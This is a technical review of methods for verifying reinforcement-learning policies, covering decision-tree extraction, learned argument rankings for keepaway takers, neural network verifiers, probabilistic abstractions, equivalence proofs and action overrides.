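*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a trained neural network into a decision tree meant to replace it. VIPER records the network's choices and fits a tree to them. It then runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and fits another tree to all the data so far. It repeats this step, for 80 rounds in one experiment. MARLeME, by contrast, uses only states that the original agent reached, so its data contain little information about how to recover from the extracted model's mistakes.

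VIPER also gives more weight to states where the worst action would lose a lot of reward. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the network, and let V(s) be the expected total reward from following the network throughout. The weight of s is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions. If every action leads to about the same expected reward, the weight is close to zero, because the tree's choice in that state makes little difference.

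An example from Bastani and colleagues shows why fidelity to the expert alone is a poor target for a model that will be deployed. A corridor has a large prize behind a side door near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The expert walks left and goes through the door. One copy walks left but misses the door, and earns nothing because of that single mistake. Another always walks right, so it disagrees with the expert at almost every step but earns nearly the full amount.

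The weighting also produced smaller trees. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score at Atari Pong, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. MARLeME could use the same weighting, because the trained takers already have a learned value for each action. For each recorded choice, the program could add the estimated loss from choosing wrongly to an arrow, instead of adding one.

Bastani and colleagues verified trees for three games.

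| Game | Size of tree | What they proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | at each of five states, small changes to the input do not change the action | under 2.9 s per state |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes, before repair | the paddle never misses the ball | under 5 s |
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | the pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, another tree | 3 nodes | from close to upright, the pole returns to upright | 3.9 s |

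The Atari result does not establish whether the agent wins, because Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the game moves the ball. For the simplified version, which they wrote themselves with a wall in place of the opponent, they proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies to the next 40 steps, so a short check covers a game of any length. The proof requires a minimum vertical speed, since a ball moving almost horizontally could take arbitrarily long to return.

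(As printed, the formula for the ball's movement joins its cases with "or" where it needs "and", which leaves the movement unrestricted. This mistake could make a good tree look faulty but could not hide a fault. The program must have used a correct version, or the proof would have failed.)

The tree for simplified Pong had played 50 perfect games before Z3 found a case in which it loses. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Adding one rule at the top of the tree fixed the problem, as did lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. The original network did not fail in that state, but Bastani and colleagues say they could not tell whether it failed in others. Their proof applies only to the repaired tree, so the network remains unverified.

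The cart-pole proofs are more limited. Ten steps is a twentieth of an episode, and the solver used a linear approximation of the physics. The stability result, in the last row, is for a new tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion, not from a learned agent. They did this because neither the trained network nor its tree was stable. Both had perfect scores, but the reward required only that the pole not fall.

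Trees can also become too large to verify easily. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. Bastani and colleagues report no proof about this tree.

### Learning the ranking directly

ORLA, the ranking learner that Otero and colleagues built, chooses arguments one at a time, strongest first. At each step, a neural network takes a 39 × 39 table of zeros and ones that records which arguments already rank above others, and outputs a probability for each argument not yet placed. The program then draws the next argument at random using those probabilities.

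After 39 choices the ranking is complete, and the takers play a match with it. The only reward is the negative of the match's length, given when the match ends. The learning algorithm then raises the probability of choices that led to shorter matches than usual. When training ends, the program picks the most probable argument at each step and keeps the resulting ranking. The takers then play with this ranking and don't use the network.

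The published errors imply that match lengths average about 9 seconds with a standard deviation of nearly 5, so one match is a very noisy score and the search needs many matches to tell two good rankings apart.

Otero and colleagues tested two versions. In one, each of the 39 arguments has its own place in the ranking. In the other, all arguments of the same kind share the average of their places, so the whole team has a single ranking of five kinds. The table shows average match lengths in seconds over 1,000 matches; shorter is better.

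| Takers | 30 × 30 field | 40 × 40 field (training) | 60 × 60 field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 8.16 | 13.32 | 14.83 |
| Expert's ranking | 7.06 | 9.68 | 13.27 |
| Original trained takers | 7.28 | 9.14 | 14.99 |
| Model extracted from them | 8.02 | 12.16 | 19.96 |
| ORLA, one place per argument | 7.13 | 9.23 | 13.71 |
| ORLA, one place per kind | 7.19 | 8.67 | 13.29 |

On the training field, 9.23 and 9.14 are too close to tell apart. The advantage of 8.67 over 9.14 is about twice its standard error. On the largest field, both learned rankings clearly beat the original takers, but so does the expert's ranking, which involved no learning. Good play on an unfamiliar field therefore seems to come mostly from the arguments.

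The errors reflect variation between matches. Otero and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so another run of ORLA might produce a better or worse ranking. The original takers used tile coding, an older and simpler method than deep learning, so the results do not show that a ranking could perform as well as a modern neural network.

The ranking is itself the agent, so nothing is lost in copying. But the agent may still break the expert's heuristics, because the reward depends only on match length. Both learned versions put tackling first, so they satisfy the tackling heuristic. They differ on whether they satisfy another reasonable heuristic, which says that a taker should mark the keeper with which it makes the smallest angle, unless it is nearest to the ball or also makes the smallest angle with another keeper.

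The version with one place per kind satisfies this rule. "Smallest angle" ranks second, so only a tackling argument or another "smallest angle" argument could keep the taker's argument out of the grounded extension, and the rule's conditions exclude both. The version with one place per argument breaks the rule in this state:

| K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | Taker 1 | Taker 2 | Taker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
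| (0, 0) | (−10, 0) | (12, 14) | (0, 20) | (−6, 1) | (7, 12) | (0, 4) |

Taker 3 is nearest to K1, so it tackles K1. Taker 2 makes the smallest angle with K3 and with no other keeper, but it is also the closest taker to K4. The learned ranking puts C(2,4), the argument for marking K4, above A(2,3), the argument for marking K3, so taker 2 marks K4. This is poor play because it leaves K3 free when taker 3 already stands in the path of a pass to K4.

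The tackling guarantee would be easy to build into the search. If every ranking began with the three tackling arguments, ORLA would only have to order the other 36, and every ranking it tried would satisfy the heuristic. For rules that are harder to build in, the program could check each finished ranking before play and discard any that failed. Neither change would help if the expert's arguments could not express good play.

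### Verifying the network itself

A neural network verifier takes a trained policy, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and determines whether any of the inputs produces a forbidden output. For the tackling heuristic, the inputs would be all states in which the taker is nearest to K1, and the forbidden outputs would be those that give another action a higher score than tackling. The verifier checks the trained policy itself rather than a model extracted from it, so a proof applies directly to the trained agent.

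*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes two main kinds of tool. Exact solvers search for an input that breaks the property, much as Z3 does for a ranking. Range-based tools calculate the possible outputs for a whole range of inputs at once.

Suppose a tiny network gives tackling a score of 1 + x and marking a score of 2x, where x lies between 0 and 0.6. Tackling then scores between 1 and 1.6, and marking between 0 and 1.2. These ranges overlap, so the tool cannot yet prove that tackling always scores higher, although it does. The tool then splits the inputs at 0.3. In the lower half, tackling scores at least 1 and marking at most 0.6. In the upper half, tackling scores at least 1.3 and marking at most 1.2. Tackling scores higher in both halves, which completes the proof.

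Real networks can need a huge number of splits, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially. The better tools reduce it by keeping track of how the scores vary together. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues report, such tools coped better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. (The survey's formal definition counts a range as a violation only if all its outputs are forbidden. A single forbidden output breaks the property, so a proof has to rule out every one.)

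Trees were much easier to check than networks in 2018. To compare with their Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the same seven inputs and ran Reluplex, one of the exact solvers, on the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

Some newer tools map the whole region of inputs where a policy makes a forbidden choice. An exact map for one aircraft collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds. Approximate methods covered about 90% of the region in 0.3 to 13 seconds. Partial maps cannot prove safety, but they show where to retrain the policy or override it.

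The trained takers use tile coding rather than neural networks, but a solver could treat them similarly, because tile coding only looks up stored numbers and adds them. The condition for tackling is also simple, because it compares the takers' distances from K1.

Marzari and colleagues count a team as violating a property when at least one agent breaks it by its own choice. This definition misses duplicate marking, which involves more than one agent. A verifier can rule out duplicate marking only by analysing both agents' policies together, and the same is true for extracted models.

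Marzari and colleagues also list networks with memory, transformers and long runs among the open problems. There are no standard benchmarks yet for properties of whole runs, and checking these properties also requires a model of the environment.

### Abstractions that cover every behaviour

A simplified model can support a proof about the agent if it includes everything the agent might do. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, build such models for neural policies in games and planning problems. The method works as follows:

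1. Choose some yes-or-no statements about the state, such as "x + y is at most 1", and group together all states that give the same answers.
2. Draw an arrow from one group to another if the first contains any state where the network chooses an action that can lead to the second. A solver answers this question using a formula for the whole network.
3. Calculate the greatest chance of reaching an unsafe group.

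Every real run follows some path through this graph, so if the graph is safe, the policy is safe. Like the graphs that Le and colleagues built, this one may contain paths the agent never takes. If the program finds an unsafe path, it checks whether the network could follow it. If the network could not, the program adds a statement that separates the states it had wrongly grouped and repeats the calculation.

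Models fitted to recordings, such as MARLeME's rankings or the drones' decision trees, can leave out behaviour that was never recorded. In this graph, an arrow is missing only if the solver has shown that the behaviour is impossible.

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 cases using small networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 units each. The program finished 16 of them within its limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The proofs apply to the networks themselves, but in ten of the 16 cases they show that the policy has at least a 95% chance of failing from its worst starting state. The strongest guarantee was for a policy that rearranges four blocks without leaving too many on the table. The program took about two hours to prove that this policy has at most a 19% chance of failing.

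Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to continuous states and to policies that choose actions at random. They divide the states into regions, calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action within each region, and assume the worst combination at every step. They prove that the resulting failure probability is never lower than the real policy's over the same number of steps.

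| Task | Steps covered | Upper limit on failure | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0 | 1–2 min |
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 to 63% | 30–111 min |
| Follow a car without hitting it | 7 | 3.1% to 62% | 29–176 min |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 5.7% | 69–71 min |

The ranges in the third column come from drawing the regions in different ways for the same policy. With a wide range of starts, one set of rectangular regions gave the bouncing ball a limit of 63%, but using octagonal regions proved that it never fails within 20 steps. A high limit can therefore mean the regions are too coarse rather than that the policy is dangerous. The short horizons are harder to overcome, because Bacci and Parker mostly stopped at the longest run they could check in three hours.

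One formula in their paper would also invalidate the guarantee if someone programmed it as printed. The highest possible probability of one action should be calculated from the lowest possible scores of the others, but the formula uses one minus those scores. For two actions that always score 0 and −5, the action that scores 0 has a probability of 99.3%, but the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.2%. Their program may well calculate the limit correctly, but the theorem holds only if it does.

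Something similar should be possible for Takeaway. The conditions of the 39 arguments divide the states into at most 139,968 patterns. For each pattern, a solver could list every action that the trained taker chooses in at least one matching state, whereas a ranking gives a single action. If "tackle" were the only action listed for every pattern where the taker is nearest, the trained taker would provably follow the heuristic. Vinzent and colleagues' program would have to be changed to do this, because it needs whole-number states and linear statements, while comparing distances between positions requires squaring.

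### Proving that the model and the agent are identical

If the extracted model and the agent choose the same action in every state, every proof about the model's behaviour also holds for the agent. The published Takeaway models do not meet this condition, because their fidelity is below 100%, meaning they sometimes choose a different action from the agent. Meeting it requires a lossless extraction method.

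Some models that make single decisions can be replaced with smaller, equivalent ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a method for large collections of decision trees that vote on an answer. It selects a smaller collection, searches all possible inputs for one on which the two collections give different answers, adds that input as a constraint and selects again. When the search finds no such input, the smaller collection is an exact replacement. For certain neural networks, a solver can also identify units that are always on or always off for the permitted inputs. These units can be removed or merged without changing the network's output for those inputs.

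The same loop could improve an extracted ranking. A solver would look for a state in which the ranking and the trained taker disagree, and the program would add that state to the record and extract the ranking again. With only 39 arguments, the loop would probably end with a set of states that no ranking can fit. Those states would still be useful, because the expert could use them to see which arguments are missing.

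Agents with memory are harder to guarantee, since their next action depends on everything that has happened. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied small neural controllers that do arithmetic on a grid. At each step, the controller reads a symbol, writes a symbol, then either moves to a neighbouring square or stops. It learns from recordings of an expert program's reads, writes and moves, without access to the expert's internal state. Other controllers learned to simulate Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that can carry out any algorithm.

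Some of the binary addition controllers were trained on as few as 25 recordings, with numbers of at most three digits, and then correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits. The longest of these additions took about 50 million steps, all correct. But this does not prove that a controller always adds correctly. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty controller that makes no errors on inputs of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and calculate how long the test inputs must be to establish that they always agree.

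They therefore extracted explicit step-by-step programs from the trained controllers. One method groups similar internal states together, and another keeps only the most probable next state and action. GPT-6 Astra then wrote proofs that eight of the extracted programs behave exactly like the expert's on every valid input, however long. Applying these proofs to the neural controllers requires one of two further conditions, depending on the extraction method:

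- *Graph stability.* Adding any further run of the neural controller to the sample would leave the extracted program unchanged, apart from the names of its states.
- *Bounded leakage.* At every step of every run, the controller's internal state stays within a distance ε of the extracted program's state. This distance and the rounding errors must together be too small to change the chosen action. In symbols, ε + 2ρ < μ, where ρ limits the rounding error in each score and μ is the smallest lead that a correct action has over its rivals.

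Under either condition, they prove that the neural controller and the extracted program take the same actions on all valid inputs. But they have only tested whether these conditions hold. In one example, the extracted program stopped changing after 23 recorded runs, but another run could still change it. Graph stability also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires that no run ever show new behaviour.

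A bound on leakage seems easier to prove, because it is a limit on a number. In the trained arithmetic controllers, the probability of the intended next state is within about 0.00000012 of one. If that much leaked at each step and the leaks added up, the total would exceed 0.98 within about 8 million steps, enough to overwhelm even a nearly perfect lead. Similar controllers worked correctly for far longer, so their errors evidently do not accumulate this way, but there is no proof that they never do.

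These controllers are also a favourable case, because they read only a handful of symbols and an exact algorithm exists for them to learn. A taker, however, reads continuous distances and angles, and there is no reason to expect a short program to reproduce its choices exactly.

A neural network can also be exactly equivalent to an argument graph without any simplification. In 2021, Nico Potyka showed that a common type of neural network is already a weighted argument graph. Each unit is an argument, a positive connection is support and a negative connection is an attack. An argument's initial strength is σ(b), where b is the unit's bias (a learned constant) and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Its final strength is σ(b + s), where s is the sum of each incoming connection's weight times the strength of the argument it comes from. This is also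 the formula for the unit's output, so an argument's final strength always equals its unit's output.

For example, an argument with b = 0 has an initial strength of 0.5. If it has a supporter of strength 0.8 with weight 2 and an attacker of strength 0.6 with weight −1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and the final strength is σ(1), or about 0.73.

This removes the problem of transfer, but verification is still as hard as before. The graph has as many arguments as the network has units, and a typical argument has no meaning like "K3 is open". The proofs about rankings do not apply to the graph, because it has degrees of strength instead of a grounded extension. Proving anything about its decisions would still require a network verifier or an equally powerful tool.

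### Overriding the agent

An override is a small program that checks the heuristic's condition before each action. When the condition holds and no exception applies, the program replaces the agent's choice with the recommended one. In symbols, the deployed policy is

π′(s) = a if C(s) and not E(s), and π(s) otherwise.

This policy follows the heuristic in every state, whatever the trained agent π does. This is true by the policy's definition, so it holds even if π contains a hidden trigger or keeps learning.

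Overriding a trained policy's actions can improve its performance. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) describes LEGIBLE, a system that finds rules in a trained policy's behaviour and extends them using symmetries known to an expert. For example, a policy that turns left to avoid an obstacle on the right should presumably turn right to avoid one on the left. LEGIBLE enforces the extended rules and keeps those that raise the agent's reward. It was tested in eleven environments, all versions of Pac-Man or motorway driving. It found weaknesses in every one, and enforcing suitable rules improved performance.

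That procedure selects rules for their effect on reward. A safety rule must stay even if it lowers reward, so its effect on play is harder to predict. Otero's taker 1, for example, seems to have learned to stay with K4 and leave the ball to taker 2. Forcing taker 1 to tackle whenever it is nearest could win the ball sooner, or it could free K4 for a pass that the team never learned to handle. Overrides also lead to states that the agent rarely met in training, so earlier measurements of its failure rate no longer apply, and the tester has to measure the combined system.

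Training the agent with the override in place can reduce this problem. In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) trained simulated agents this way to collect flags while avoiding cameras. Their program first builds a simplified model of the game and uses Storm to find joint plans that keep the risk of being caught low enough. During training, a shield blocks any action outside the chosen plan. The blocked agent stays where it is and receives a penalty, so it learns to avoid such actions.

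El Mqirmi and colleagues expect the shield to be unnecessary after training. Removing it would also remove the guarantee, because an agent that has learned to avoid blocked actions may still choose one in an unfamiliar state. If the shield rarely intervenes, leaving it on has little downside. El Mqirmi and colleagues also warn that a shield that intervenes too often can prevent agents from finding the best policy.

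Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have mostly demonstrated shields in small environments with a limited number of distinct states. To guarantee an outcome, such as never being caught, a shield needs a model of the environment to determine which actions are dangerous. An override that enforces "tackle if nearest" needs no such model, but it guarantees only that the agent will try to tackle.

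The guarantee also depends on what the taker perceives. If taker 1 is nearest to K1 but overestimates its own distance, the condition can appear false, and the override then does nothing. A safety margin can fix this if the size of the errors is known. Suppose every distance estimate is within 0.5 units of the truth. The nearest taker's estimate of its own distance is then at most 1 unit above its estimate for any teammate. If the override makes a taker tackle whenever its own estimate is at most 1 unit above its estimate for every teammate, the nearest taker always tackles.

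The drawback is that a taker up to 2 units farther from K1 than the nearest taker may also tackle, which can leave a keeper unmarked. Larger errors require a larger margin, which causes more unnecessary tackles. No margin is enough if the errors have no known limit, as when a sensor can miss a player completely.

Overrides work best for one or two important rules. With more rules, the override needs a ranking to settle conflicts. An override that enforced all the expert's arguments would be the expert's policy, and the trained taker would choose its own action only when it received no recommendation. Likewise, overriding the agent whenever it disagrees with an extracted model is the same as deploying that model.

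### Choosing a route

An override is the way to guarantee the tackling heuristic alone that takes the least work when the takers are already trained. Every method also needs a model of the keepers and the ball to guarantee properties of a whole match.

| Route | When to choose it | What the guarantee covers | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the extracted model | slightly worse play is acceptable | every property proved of the model | lost performance | the model misses an important skill |
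| Learn a ranking directly | there is no trained agent yet and good arguments are available | every property proved of the ranking | many training matches | the arguments cannot express good play, or the ranking breaks the rule |
| Verify the trained agent's decisions | the agent must stay as it is and the property concerns single decisions | all states in the chosen set of inputs | specialised tools and possibly long running times | the tool runs out of time |
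| Build an abstraction that covers every behaviour | the property concerns whole runs and the policy is small | the trained agent in the modelled environment | a model of the environment and hours of computing | the limit is too loose, or the real environment differs from the model |
| Prove that model and agent are identical | the agent is small and follows an exact procedure | every property of the model's behaviour | a lossless extraction and a proof of equivalence | one disagreement, or a condition that nobody has proved |
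| Override the agent | one or two rules matter far more than the rest | the rule, in every state as the agent perceives it | new tests and possibly worse play | sensor errors, or rules that conflict |
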